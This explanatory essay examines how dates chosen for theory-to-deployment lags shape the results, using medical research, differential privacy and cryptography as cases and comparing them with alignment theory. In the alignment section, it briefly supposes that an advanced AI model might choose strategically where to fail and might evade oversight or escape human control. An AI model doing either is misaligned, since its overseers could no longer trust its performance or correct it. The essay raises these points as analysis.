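# How the choice of start and end dates changes measured lags from theory to deployment

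## What a theory-to-deployment lag measures

A theory-to-deployment lag is the number of years between a theoretical result and its use in working systems. Health researchers measure such lags to work out what medical research is worth, since a discovery earns a higher return on the money spent if it reaches patients sooner. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) estimate that the health gains from British cardiovascular research returned 13% a year assuming a lag of 10 years, 9% assuming 17 years and 6% assuming 25. Computer scientists are more often interested in prediction, since knowing how long earlier mathematical ideas took to reach users may help them estimate how long a new one will take.

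Measuring a lag requires picking two dates, and a theory's history usually includes several candidates for each. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on lags in health research and found few that were comparable, because the papers measured between different points. It is therefore safest to define a lag narrowly, as the number of years between a stated start event and a stated end event.

### The chain of events

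Six events serve as possible starts and ends. They come in this order in a tidy history.

| Event | What happens | What fixes the date |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | Someone states the goal or concept, with or without a way to reach it | The earliest dated paper, memo, talk or letter |
| Correct definition | Someone writes the first formal statement of the property that later work keeps and builds on | A paper, which historians can pick out only in hindsight |
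| Efficient construction | Someone finds the first method that achieves the defined property at a cost users can bear | A paper or program, with its running cost |
| First product | A system in real use, outside research, starts to rely on the theory | A release date |
| Standard | A recognised body publishes a specification that tells others how to implement the theory | A publication date |
| Default use | Most users get the method without asking for it | Usage figures that pass a stated share |

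The early part of the chain matches how cryptographers describe their work. The *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023) divides theoretical cryptography into identifying a capability, rigorously defining its security requirements, and designing a mechanism that achieves it. The first mechanism is typically a proof of concept that is too slow or awkward for practical use, and applied cryptographers then have to make it usable. The chain therefore has an entry for an efficient construction but not for the first construction of any kind.

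A technique's first product can also come long before its default use. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what published statistics reveal about any one person, had reached products but not default use when Desfontaines wrote *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis on privacy engineering. He observed that the best-known uses of the technique came almost entirely from very large organisations such as Google, Apple and the US Census Bureau. He allowed for some selection bias, since researchers like to cite famous users and small firms may not write about their methods. But even among the exceptions, he found that only organisations able to hire or train experts used it.

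Real histories are less orderly than the table. *A protocol for retrospective translational science case studies of health interventions* recommends drawing a timeline for each case, but acknowledges that the work often moves back and forth between phases and may follow parallel storylines. Morris and colleagues accept the same criticism of their own linear model, but defend it because its steps are common enough across the literature to measure the time between them. That defence seems fair, provided that researchers expect three kinds of irregularity when they measure lags.

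Work on a product can send people back to the construction and then to the definition. Garfinkel (2023), a former head of the Census Bureau's centre for research on protecting confidential data, describes in the talk *Differential Privacy* how the Bureau took on the 2020 census without an algorithm that its staff knew would work. Policy makers wanted some counts left exact, and the staff built in those exceptions before they understood how they affected the mathematical guarantee, then had to cut them back. In 2021 the Bureau switched to a different variant of the definition of differential privacy.

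The chain can also skip a step, as when a company switches a method on for all its users and no recognised body writes a specification. Practice can even come before theory. Morris and colleagues reviewed a study that found doctors gave heart-attack patients the drug lidocaine preventively for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Such cases have a negative lag, and anyone who drops them from a data set should say so.

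### Three fields that offer guarantees

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met communicate in secret. Each person has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the secret key can read it. Working out the secret key from the public one is supposed to take an infeasible amount of computation, even for an attacker with the source code and unlimited expertise. *Cryptography and Encryption* points out that this security is conditional, because such schemes rely on the difficulty of a mathematical problem that nobody has proved to be hard.

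Differential privacy protects people whose data go into published statistics. Garfinkel gives the example of a class of ten in which the teacher announces an average score of 98%. A student who got 80% can work out that the other nine all got 100%. Differential privacy prevents such exact inferences by adding random noise to the published average, and it limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs, Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. The guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, unlike that of public-key cryptography. It is a matter of degree, so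 somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for how much accuracy.

Error-correcting codes protect data against noise on a telephone line, a radio link or a disk. The sender adds redundant symbols, which the receiver uses to correct errors. In the simplest code, the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, which corrects any single flipped bit in each group of three. Better codes need far less redundancy. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in 1948 that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that at any rate below it there are codes that make the chance of error as small as desired. His proof did not supply a code that engineers could use.

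Alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual work that aims to make AI systems reliably pursue intended goals, and that begins before a method for current models exists. For example, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) try to estimate a neural network's average behaviour from its internal structure, because they think good results on 100 random inputs don't establish that the network behaves well in general.

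The three older fields are natural comparisons because they also offer assurance about cases that nobody has tried. A cipher that has survived every known attack may still fall to a new one, whereas a proof covers all attacks that satisfy its assumptions. Some people who work on AI want the same kind of assurance. *MIRI's Approach*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's strategy, argues that designers of a superintelligent agent would need unusually high confidence in its safety before testing it, and that trial and error could not give them that. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) makes the link to cryptography directly, arguing that a mathematical theory of agents would let researchers prove that a design is aligned, or at least reach well-supported conjectures about it. The UK's AI Security Institute looks to information theory instead, and hopes in its research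 agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* that some intuitive concept in AI security will, once formalised, do for the subject what entropy did for information theory.

The comparison is weakest at the second event in the chain. Each older field has a property that can be stated in a line or two of mathematics. *Theory and AI Alignment*, by the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson, notes that the theorems he would like to use all presuppose a formal statement to verify, and suggests that formalising "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" may be most of the problem. Researchers also disagree about what to formalise. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals called alignment: systems that reliably do the tasks people set them, systems that do not worsen harmful social trends, and systems that do not pursue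 undesirable goals of their own and escape human control. These can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements serves the first ideal, but somebody worried about loss of control may object that it makes the model more competent and therefore better able to evade oversight. If no one has yet written the correct definition of alignment, lags that start from a definition cannot yet be measured for it.

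The guarantees also differ in what they assume about failure. Shannon's theorem concerns random noise, while cryptography assumes an opponent. Standard learning theory, which many proposed guarantees for AI draw on, is closer to Shannon's theorem because it allows a small rate of failure and treats the failures as randomly distributed. UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model might choose strategically where to fail, which would make alignment more like cryptography. The institute expects formal guarantees to support the case for a system's safety alongside other evidence.

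### Three questions that need different lags

People who ask how long theory takes to reach practice may be asking any of three things.

A funder wants to know when a research programme begun today would deliver a benefit. The programme has no theorem yet, and perhaps no definition, so the lags in earlier cases have to be measured from the first idea. They have to end at the kind of use that would deliver the benefit, which for a safety measure may well be default use. The funder also needs to know how many such programmes never delivered a benefit.

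An engineer or regulator who already has a theorem wants to know when someone will use it, so the years before the definition are irrelevant. The remaining lag depends on the method's cost and on firms' willingness to adopt it. Willingness alone can determine whether a method is deployed. Aaronson devised a way to hide a statistical signal in a language model's text without lowering the text's quality. OpenAI, where he was working, never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers, while Google DeepMind has deployed something very similar.

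Someone who wants to shorten the process needs to know which stage takes longest. Comparing stages requires a date for every event in the chain, so a single lag is not enough. In medicine, the evidence on individual stages is thin. Morris and colleagues report that policies to speed up research typically target the gaps between phases, although the literature is inconsistent about where those gaps fall and how long they last.

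Suppose someone states the idea behind a theory in year 0, a mathematician writes down the correct definition in year 10, a company releases the first product in year 14, and most users have the method by default in year 30. The measured lag could be anywhere from 4 to 30 years, depending on which start and end dates are chosen.

| Start event | Lag to first product (year 14) | Lag to default use (year 30) |
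|---|---|---|
| First idea (year 0) | 14 years | 30 years |
| Correct definition (year 10) | 4 years | 20 years |

For the funder who cares about general use, the relevant lag in this history is 30 years. For the regulator who already has a proved result, it is 20 years if the aim is general use and 4 years if one working product is enough. All three figures are correct, so a writer could make theory look fast or slow by choosing which one to quote.

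For someone trying to shorten the process, the same history divides into stages of 10, 4 and 16 years, and the longest runs from first product to default use. Which stage is longest depends on the events used to divide the history. If the record also included a standard in year 22, the 16-year stage would split into two of 8 years each, and the longest stage would be the 10 years between idea and definition. A claim about the slowest stage should therefore come with the list of events used.

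It is best to make these choices in a fixed order. The first step is to state the question, because it determines which events are relevant. The second is to choose the start and end events before looking at the results, and to define them precisely enough that another person would arrive at the same dates. A table of the lags under alternative starts and ends then shows how much the lag depends on the choice. The next step is to count the theories that nobody deployed, which a list of successes leaves out. The forecast comes last, and it should use the same start and end events for the new theory as for the old ones.

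## Reading a published lag figure: which two dates it joins

Most published lags are given only as a number of years, so readers have to check the original study for the start and end events. The best-known example comes from medicine, where writers often state that research evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. Several studies did find a lag of 17 years, but they measured it between different events.

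### Four studies that arrived at 17 years

For their review, Morris and colleagues searched Google Scholar and three other databases for phrases such as "bench to bedside" and "time lag". They found few relevant papers, so they also followed citations in both directions and looked through individual journals. For each of the 23 papers they included, they recorded the start and end of the interval and any range, mean or median. They then placed both ends on a model of the route from basic research to patient benefit.

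Some of the papers time a clinical trial from ethical approval or registration to publication. Others measure the time from a publication to a clinical guideline, or from a drug's first clinical tests to its approval. Only one measures a lag that ends at implementation in practice. The lag from application to enrolment in cancer trials is under half a year, while a history of the electrocardiogram covers 306 years.

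*Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), one source of the 17-year figure, measures from a finished study on its way to a journal to the point when doctors have put the result into practice. Grant, Green and Mason (2003) took five advances in the care of newborn babies and traced the research papers back through four generations of citations. Three of the advances took 17 years, artificial surfactant took 13 and intravenous feeding took 21. The interval in that study ends at a paper, so it measures how long a body of research took to build up, not how long patients waited. Wratschko (2009) measured from drug discovery to commercialisation and gave an average of 12 years, with 17 at the top of her range.

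The fourth 17-year figure is the lag used to estimate the return on British cardiovascular research. Buxton and colleagues (2008) found an average of 13 years from publication to guideline, then added an allowance for the time between funding and publication. Their figure averages over all the research that the guidelines cite, including recent papers, so it is probably shorter than the time since the first discovery.

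Morris and colleagues wondered whether the agreement was a coincidence. They suggested, but did not test, that citation indexes, records and memories all go back only so far, which would limit the lags anyone can measure and push different averages towards the same value. This is plausible for the studies that trace citations, but less so for Wratschko's, where 17 years is an upper limit.

The ambiguity about dates matters when someone uses the lag in a calculation. The estimated return on cardiovascular research more than halves when the assumed lag rises from 10 years to 25, because later benefits count for less. At a discount rate of 9%, £100 of health benefit is worth £42 today if it arrives in 10 years, £23 if it arrives in 17 and £12 if it arrives in 25. An analyst who used the 13 years from publication to guideline would report a higher return on the same research than one who used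 a longer lag.

### How Balas and Boren built their figure

Balas and Boren estimated the lag from rates of use, without following any discovery from the laboratory to the clinic. For each of nine medical procedures, they found a later report of how widely doctors used it and divided that rate by the number of years since a landmark clinical trial. Use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, a pace that would take it from zero to 50% in 15.6 years. They chose 50% as the end point, though they questioned whether it was high enough to count as success.

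The years in brackets in the table below are the dates of the reports that Balas and Boren cite, and the last two columns are calculated by division.

| Procedure | Landmark trial | Later rate of use | Rise per year (points) | Years to 50% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drugs | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28 |
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26 |
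| Diabetic eye exam | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 21 |
| Stool test for hidden blood | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 18 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 13 |
| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 11 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8 |

The nine procedures would take 8 to 45 years to reach 50%, and those times average about 20 years. Balas and Boren got 15.6 because they averaged the speeds and then converted the result into a time, which gives the fast procedures more influence. Their method is legitimate, but a reader who sees "an average of 17 years" will probably assume they averaged the years.

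The calculation also assumes that nobody used a procedure before its landmark trial, and that use then rose in a straight line. One start date looks like a mistake, because the paper's table gives 1993 for the diabetic foot-care trial but cites an article published in 1989. Using 1989 lowers the average rise to 3.0 points a year and increases the 15.6 years to 16.7.

### Adding up stages from different samples

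Balas and Boren then divided the 15.6 years into stages. They took a minimum of 6.3 years from earlier studies for evidence to reach reviews, papers and textbooks, and assigned the remaining 9.3 years to implementation. Adding a little over a year for the steps before publication brings the total to about 17 years.

Morris and colleagues objected that one of the borrowed stages had a range of 6 to 13 years, and that Balas and Boren had used only the bottom of it. Using the whole range, they put the lag at 17 to 23 years. This correction works only if implementation still takes 9.3 years, a figure Balas and Boren got by subtraction. If they had allowed 13.3 years for evidence to reach the textbooks, they would have been left with 2.3 years for implementation, and the total would still have been about 17. The total is therefore more robust than Morris and colleagues suggested, but the lengths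 of the separate stages are very uncertain.

Morris and colleagues found that researchers often take an average lag for one stage, measured on one topic, and add it to averages for other stages measured on other topics. Balas and Boren's own nine procedures, for example, are mostly vaccinations and screening tests, while the earlier studies they cite include a comparison of four indexing services and an analysis of heart-attack treatments, so their total doesn't come from following any single treatment through every stage.

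Median stage lengths may not add up to the median full lag, even when all the stages come from the same cases. Suppose three theories take 2, 2 and 11 years to get from definition to construction, and then 10, 1 and 1 years to get from construction to product. The median stages are 2 years and 1 year, which add up to 3. The full lags are 12, 3 and 12 years, with a median of 12. Means add up (5 and 4 make 9), but only if the same cases supply both stages.

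The dates attached to a figure can also change as people repeat it. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential American report on health care, cites Balas and Boren for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years" between the discovery of a better treatment and its incorporation into routine care. But Balas and Boren measured from a finished study to 50% use, which leaves out the years of discovery and testing that the report's wording includes.

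### One end point, many starts

Studies of drug development show clearly how much the choice of start date matters, because regulatory approval gives them a natural end date. The Office of Health Economics' *Literature review on time lags in areas relevant to the private sector* (2015) examined nine such studies and found that they differed much less in where they ended the lag than in where they started it. Four of them reported the averages below.

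| Start event | End event | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|
| First trial in humans | Regulatory decision | 8.1 years |
| Filing of the main patent | First launch | 9.5 years |
| Start of preclinical investigation | Marketing approval | 12.5 years |
| Key enabling discovery | Market introduction | 24.4 years |

The last start event is the hardest to date. For drugs found by mass screening, the researchers used the first sign of activity in a screen. For drugs designed around a known biological mechanism, they used the first clear description of that mechanism. For drugs that drew on older classes of drug, they could give only a rough date.

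The end date also needs checking, because its label can be misleading. The study that measures to "first launch" defines this in its appendix as approval, and another uses "commercialisation" in the same sense. Patients may wait longer, because many countries negotiate prices after approval. In 11 European countries, the average delay between marketing authorisation and patient access ranged from 88 to 392 days.

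Mansfield's often-quoted 7-year lag from academic research to commercial use depends on a late start date. In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1991) surveyed research executives at 76 major American firms about products and processes the firms introduced between 1975 and 1985. He counted those that, without recent academic research, the firms could not have developed or could have developed only after a delay of at least a year. These made up about 11% of new products and 9% of new processes, and the mean lag from the academic finding to the first commercial introduction was 7.0 years.

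When an innovation needed several findings, Mansfield measured the lag from the last one. In the chain from first idea to default use, his start date is therefore closer to an efficient construction than to a first idea. He also counted research as "recent" only if it came within 15 years of the innovation, so no lag in his sample could be longer than that. He chose the limit to be conservative, and acknowledged that some people in the drug industry thought it too short.

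It is hard to tell how much this limit matters. An earlier study by Gellman, which had no such limit, found a mean lag of 7.2 years for innovations between 1953 and 1973. That is somewhat reassuring, although Mansfield warned that the two data sets were in many ways not comparable.

The 7 years is also an average across industries whose lags range from 4.2 years for instruments to 9.8 for metals. Mansfield weighted the industries equally, so his 6 metals firms count as much as his 25 information-processing firms. He left out the oil industry because he could not get reliable data on enough of its innovations.

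### Overlapping stages and the Covid-19 vaccines

The stages from research to use often overlap, but all these figures treat them as a single line. In *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020) describe a matrix they published in 2015 to record these overlaps. Its four main tracks are discovery research, research in humans, public policy and clinical practice, and each can continue after the next has begun.

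To fill in the matrix, the researchers started with nearly 200 possible milestones and cut them to 11, including the first patient recruited, the main publication, regulatory approval and the point at which a treatment becomes standard practice. They then measured the time on each track up to the start of the next. In their study of screening for swollen abdominal arteries, an early trial began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the first large randomised trial had already started in 1989, so the early trial added 5 years to the total, not 7. Adding up the full length of each trial would count the years from 1989 to 1991 twice.

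They tested the matrix on seven cases in heart disease and mental health. They measured the lag from when a treatment had been defined and chosen for testing to the start of its national roll-out in Britain, and it was generally longer than 17 years. The choice of start date was still partly arbitrary. For smoking reduction, they gave one lag from the first evidence that smoking causes illness and another from the first evidence about passive smoking.

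The group also proposed calling the whole period "time elapsed" and keeping "time lag" for delays that somebody could usefully remove, since some steps, such as safety testing, take time for good reason. Few other writers make this distinction, so it helps to check which sense a paper uses.

In June 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was approved, Hanney and colleagues asked whether developers could produce one in 17 months instead of 17 years. They did not formally set a start date, but their account implies January 2020, when a Chinese team published the virus's genetic sequence. The lag would end when a vaccine was in use as a standard procedure in at least some countries, which would be June 2021 if it took 17 months.

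This start leaves out a lot of research that the vaccines relied on. The University of Oxford's Jenner Institute and the American company Inovio had been working on vaccines for MERS, a related coronavirus. The Oxford team had also built a vaccine platform, a reusable carrier that researchers can adapt to a new disease. Hanney and colleagues acknowledge that the team's discovery research goes back well before January 2020.

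*COVID-19 Vaccination*, a review of the vaccines' development, notes that earlier projects on the 2003 SARS virus had pointed to its spike protein as a promising target, before researchers gave priority to other diseases. Measured from 2003, the same vaccines would have a lag of about 18 years in June 2021. That is probably too long, since the SARS projects stopped and much of the later work was new. But January 2020 is too late a start for a comparison with medicine's 17-year figure, most versions of which include years of earlier research.

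Hanney and colleagues attribute the speed to more money, parallel work, a willingness to take risks, faster procedures and platforms. The first four shorten the time after the virus appears. Platforms also allow some of the work to be done before the virus appears, so they reduce the measured lag more than they reduce the total effort.

### Rules of thumb and looser claims

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Brooks gives general time scales without a data set. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and that well-engineered software takes 20 years or more to reach mass use. He expects hardware to take longer, and reshaping the economy to take over 50 years. He treats hype as a separate time scale because people mistake its pace for the pace of research or adoption.

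Brooks's first scale ends at a laboratory demonstration and his deployment scale begins at a finished product, so adding 10 to 20 years to 20 leaves out the engineering in between. The total of 30 to 40 years is therefore not the full time software takes to get from idea to mass use. His examples also show how much the choice of start date changes the lag. Linux, the free operating system, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012, 21 years later. Measured from 1969, when work began on Unix, the system Linux was modelled on, the lag is 43 years. Brooks chose his cases to illustrate a point, so they are useful for checking whether a forecast is plausible but can't be used to calculate an average lag.

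*The Cryptography Lag*, an essay by Evervault, a company that sells encryption tools, defines the lag as the distance by which systems in use trail academic cryptography. It attributes the lag to computing requirements, patents, slow standardisation and tools that are easy to misuse, and argues that some delay is necessary because new schemes need years of scrutiny before anyone should trust them. This explanation may be sound, but the essay gives no start event, end event or number of years, so it can't be used to say how long cryptography takes to reach users.

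### A checklist for any quoted lag

- Start: find the dated event that begins the interval, and check whether the product relied on work done before it.
- End: find the event that closes the interval. If it concerns use, look for the share of users, and if it concerns a launch, check that the word doesn't mean approval.
- Sample: note which cases the researchers measured, from which field and period, and whether the same cases supplied every stage.
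- Average: check whether the figure is a mean, a median or the middle of a range. For drugs measured from the key enabling discovery, the mean was 24.4 years but the median was 19, because a few very slow cases raised the mean.
- Spread: look for the shortest and longest cases. In one British study that Morris and colleagues reviewed, by Grant and colleagues (2000), the average time from publication to guideline was 8 years, but individual papers ranged from 0 to 49.
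- Missing cases: ask which cases the method could never have included. Mansfield excluded lags of more than 15 years, and Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues worked backwards from papers with over 1,000 citations. Neither method could pick up a discovery that nobody ever used.

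## Choosing the start: first idea, correct definition or efficient construction

The average lags for new drugs range from 8.1 to 24.4 years, mainly because researchers measured from different starting events. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the averages come from different studies of different drugs. Differential privacy allows a cleaner comparison because the lag can be measured from several start dates to the same end date. That end date is August 2021, when the US Census Bureau issued the redistricting file from the 2020 census, which states use to redraw their electoral districts. The lag ranges from 15 to 56 years, depending on the start date.

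### Four possible starts for differential privacy

The oldest candidate for a start date comes from survey research. People often refuse to answer embarrassing questions, or lie. Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), proposed giving each respondent a spinner that points to group A with probability p and to group B otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to the group they belong to. Suppose 40% of people belong to group A and p is 0.75. Then 45% of respondents will say yes (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25), and the interviewer can work back from 45% to 40% without learning which group anyone is in. The spinner makes the estimate less precise. With p at 0.75 and an evenly split population, it takes about 400 respondents to match the precision of 100 truthful answers to a direct question.

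Warner's 1965 method, randomised response, satisfies the 2006 definition of differential privacy. A member of group A says yes with probability 0.75 and a member of group B with probability 0.25, so either answer is at most three times as likely from one as from the other, and ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. But Warner wanted honest answers to surveys, and did not propose a general standard for privacy. His method also differs from the Census Bureau's, which collects true answers and adds the noise afterwards. Garfinkel describes randomised response as the method that Google, Apple and Microsoft use, so 1965 is a more natural start for their products than for the census. Survey researchers made little use of it. Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found "surprisingly few applications".

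In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius defined disclosure as occurring when published statistics let someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than would be possible without those statistics. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) repeats this definition almost word for word. The report adopted it because earlier definitions, including Fellegi's from 1972, did not cover every kind of disclosure that agencies met in practice. It also warned agencies not to aim for zero risk of disclosure in this sense, since that would end a large proportion of their releases.

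Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet Dalenius's definition. Suppose somebody knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that gives average heights by nationality then reveals her height, even if she isn't in it. The proof generalises this example. Users of a useful database must learn something they didn't know, and an informant who has seen the data can use that knowledge as a key to encrypt a damaging fact. The encrypted message reveals nothing by itself, but anyone who consults the database can decode it. Dalenius therefore contributed the question and the idea of comparing what people can learn with and without the statistics, but the field had to abandon his standard.

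In *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied a database whose administrator adds noise to the answers, and found a limit that every method has to respect. According to Dwork and Nissim's summary in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, if the number of queries isn't small compared with the size of the database, protecting privacy takes so much noise that the database becomes almost useless. To stop an attacker with realistic computing power from reconstructing nearly the whole database, the noise has to be at least on the order of the square root of the number of records, which is about 1,000 for a million people.

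In 2016 Tammy Adams used this kind of attack to reconstruct individual records for Fairfax County from the tables that the Census Bureau had published after the 2010 census. According to Garfinkel, the Bureau cited the threat of reconstruction to justify its move to differential privacy.

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues published the definition in 2006, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, along with a way to meet it. The sensitivity S of a statistic is the most that one person's record can change it. To meet the definition, it is enough to add a random amount of noise y, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|y|/S). One person can change a count by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1. At ε = 0.1 the noise added to a count has an average size of about 10 people, whether the database holds a thousand records or a million. The definition and an efficient way to meet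 it therefore both date from 2006.

| Start | Contribution | Lag to August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1965, Warner | A method that hides individual answers | 56 years |
| 1977, Dalenius | A formal account of disclosure | 44 years |
| 2003, Dinur and Nissim | A proof of how much noise privacy requires | 18 years |
| 2006, Dwork and colleagues | The definition and a general method | 15 years |

### First ideas and the look-back window

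A funder deciding whether to back a new research programme needs lags measured from the first idea, but historians can nearly always find an earlier one. Dwork and colleagues call adding noise a "venerable" approach, cite a survey of its many variants up to 1989, and name a 1980 paper by Denning as the closest earlier work. Congress made census records confidential in 1879, and if that counts as the first statement of the goal, the lag to 2021 is 142 years.

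A lag measured from a distant first idea may also include long periods when few people were working on the problem. Dwork notes that computer security researchers studied privacy in databases, then seem to have dropped the subject for more than two decades, until work by Agrawal and Srikant and privacy breaches demonstrated by Sweeney revived it. Statisticians kept working on the problem during that time, but the 44 years since Dalenius are a poor guide to how long it would have taken with steady effort.

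Two American studies in the 1960s came to opposite conclusions about basic research, partly because they looked back over different periods. In Project Hindsight, the Defense Department traced 20 weapons systems back to the advances that made them better than their predecessors. Its teams looked back about 20 years and identified roughly 700 key events. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science, and credited only 0.3%, about two events, to research with no practical aim.

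The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then commissioned TRACES (*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, 1968). Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, back about 50 years. They attributed 70% of the 341 key events to research done without an application in mind, 20% to research with a practical mission, and 10% to development. The research done without an application in mind peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, mostly outside the period that Hindsight covered.

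The window probably accounts for much of the disagreement, but not all of it. TRACES found that about 90% of the undirected work was complete ten years before the innovation. The rest, about 24 events, would have fallen within a 20-year window, but Hindsight found about two. The choice of cases must also have mattered, since Hindsight studied weapons and TRACES studied innovations with well-known scientific roots. Hindsight also compared its weapons with earlier ones, which left out any science that both generations relied on. Each study's result also suited its sponsor's budget interests.

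A researcher who wants to start from first ideas should therefore choose one look-back period before collecting cases and use it for every case. The measured lag will be too short for any theory that originated before that period.

### Definitions that look correct only later

A definition is much easier to date than an idea because it has a publication date, but it can be hard to know which definition to date. In 2006 there were several ways of defining privacy in databases. Sweeney's k-anonymity (2002) required each person's published record to be indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 others. Agrawal and Srikant had measured privacy by the size of the noise, until others pointed out that this ignored what an attacker could infer from the overall distribution of the data. Another proposal protected people from being singled out, and the definitions that Dinur, Nissim, Dwork and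 others had used since 2003 tolerated a large loss of privacy if it was very unlikely.

In their original 2006 paper, Dwork and colleagues called the property that eventually won out "ε-indistinguishability". According to *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, Michael Schroeder of Microsoft suggested "differential privacy", and the term first appeared in Dwork's other 2006 paper. By 2015 the bloggers were calling it one of the greatest definitions of the century, and in 2017 the original paper won the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science. Somebody choosing a start date when the original paper came out could not have used the name or the later praise to identify it.

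Even in hindsight, the start date is not fully settled. Dwork and colleagues wrote that their basic definition was one that Evfimievski and others had published in 2003, adapted to cover a user who asks a series of questions. Starting from 2003 gives a lag of 18 years. In the 2017 journal version of their paper, they also redefined neighbouring databases as those that differ by adding or removing one person's record, rather than replacing it, which can change ε by a factor of 2. The Census Bureau eventually used a still later variant.

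*Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, a news page from Harvard's engineering school, still dates the theory to 2006. A better reason for choosing that year is that later researchers built on its version of the theory. That version includes rules for adding up the privacy lost over many releases. Garfinkel calls these rules the real breakthrough, and they let engineers build large systems from small parts.

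Moving the start date by a few years can reverse a comparison between fields. Garfinkel compares differential privacy with public-key cryptography on a single timeline. His "year 0" covers 1976 to 1978 for cryptography and both 2003 and 2006 for differential privacy, but he counts from 1978 and 2006. HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, then arrives in year 16 and the redistricting data in year 15. Counting from the earliest dates, 1976 and 2003, both took 18 years. Counting from 1976 and 2006, differential privacy was three years faster, but from 1978 and 2003 it was two years slower.

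### Efficient constructions and the point at which something becomes possible

An efficient construction is a sensible start date for engineers who already have a working method and care little about the years before it existed. However, starting there makes theory seem to reach deployment quickly, because it leaves out the time spent looking for a method. Cryptographers proposed computing on encrypted data in 1978 and had no full solution until 2009, so a lag measured from that solution omits 31 years.

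Whether a construction is efficient also depends on the task. The 2006 method was accurate and took little computation for a single count, but the Census Bureau needed consistent figures for 8,132,968 blocks and every larger area containing them. The simplest approach was to add noise to each block separately. If the errors are independent, the error in a national total is then about 2,850 times the error in one block (the square root of the number of blocks).

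The Bureau's staff instead developed a "top-down" algorithm. It adds noise separately to the figures for the nation, states, counties and smaller areas, then adjusts them so that the parts add up to the whole. The staff couldn't develop it on confidential records, so they tested it on the 1940 census, which was old enough to be public. By July 2019 Garfinkel could show that the algorithm was much more accurate than the block-by-block approach. If this was the efficient construction for the census, the lag was 2 years, compared with 15 years if measured from the 2006 method.

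Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of technology, argues that nobody is really "waiting" for an invention until it is technically possible and has a market, which gives a general rule for choosing the start date. A proof of concept does not make an invention technically possible in this sense, because it must also be powerful, efficient and reliable enough for practical use. Early light bulbs, for example, burned out too quickly. Crawford had once wondered why navies took until the late 1700s to adopt something as simple as flag signalling, but then learned that sailors needed telescopes to make out flags at a distance. This moves the start date much later.

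For the census, the market gate arguably opened in 2016, when the Bureau's staff learned that its old protections were vulnerable. That would make the lag 5 years. The technical gate is harder to date. According to a project history that Garfinkel cites, the major improvements in accuracy came in spring 2021, largely because the Bureau allowed a much bigger privacy loss. If the method became practical only then, the lag was a few months. A strict standard of practicality can make almost any lag disappear, because people often learn that a method is good enough only by preparing it for release.

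Crawford's rule is also hard to prove wrong. He writes that he can't immediately think of a gap that his model fails to explain, but whenever an invention seems late, a historian can look for another missing part, as with the telescope. The rule is useful for explaining a delay after the fact, but to measure one, researchers need to write down in advance which parts and what performance they require.

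The standard a researcher chooses for the start date can change the result a great deal. Suppose a researcher asked an AI model when somebody could first have built a working example of each of 100 inventions. The model might put that date within 50 years of the actual invention for 60 of them, or for 90 under a stricter test of what was possible.

The researcher might conclude that most inventions appear fairly soon after they become possible, at least on a historical scale. But the difference between 60 and 90 would come entirely from how strictly the model judged what was possible. Nobody could check the model's dates directly, because there is no record of when somebody could have built a thing that nobody built, and information about when the invention really happened might influence those dates. The list would also include only inventions that succeeded. A band of 50 years is too wide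 to help with differential privacy, where three of the four lags would fall inside it. This kind of clock also stops at the invention, so it doesn't measure the years from invention to use.

### Secret discoveries and practice that came before theory

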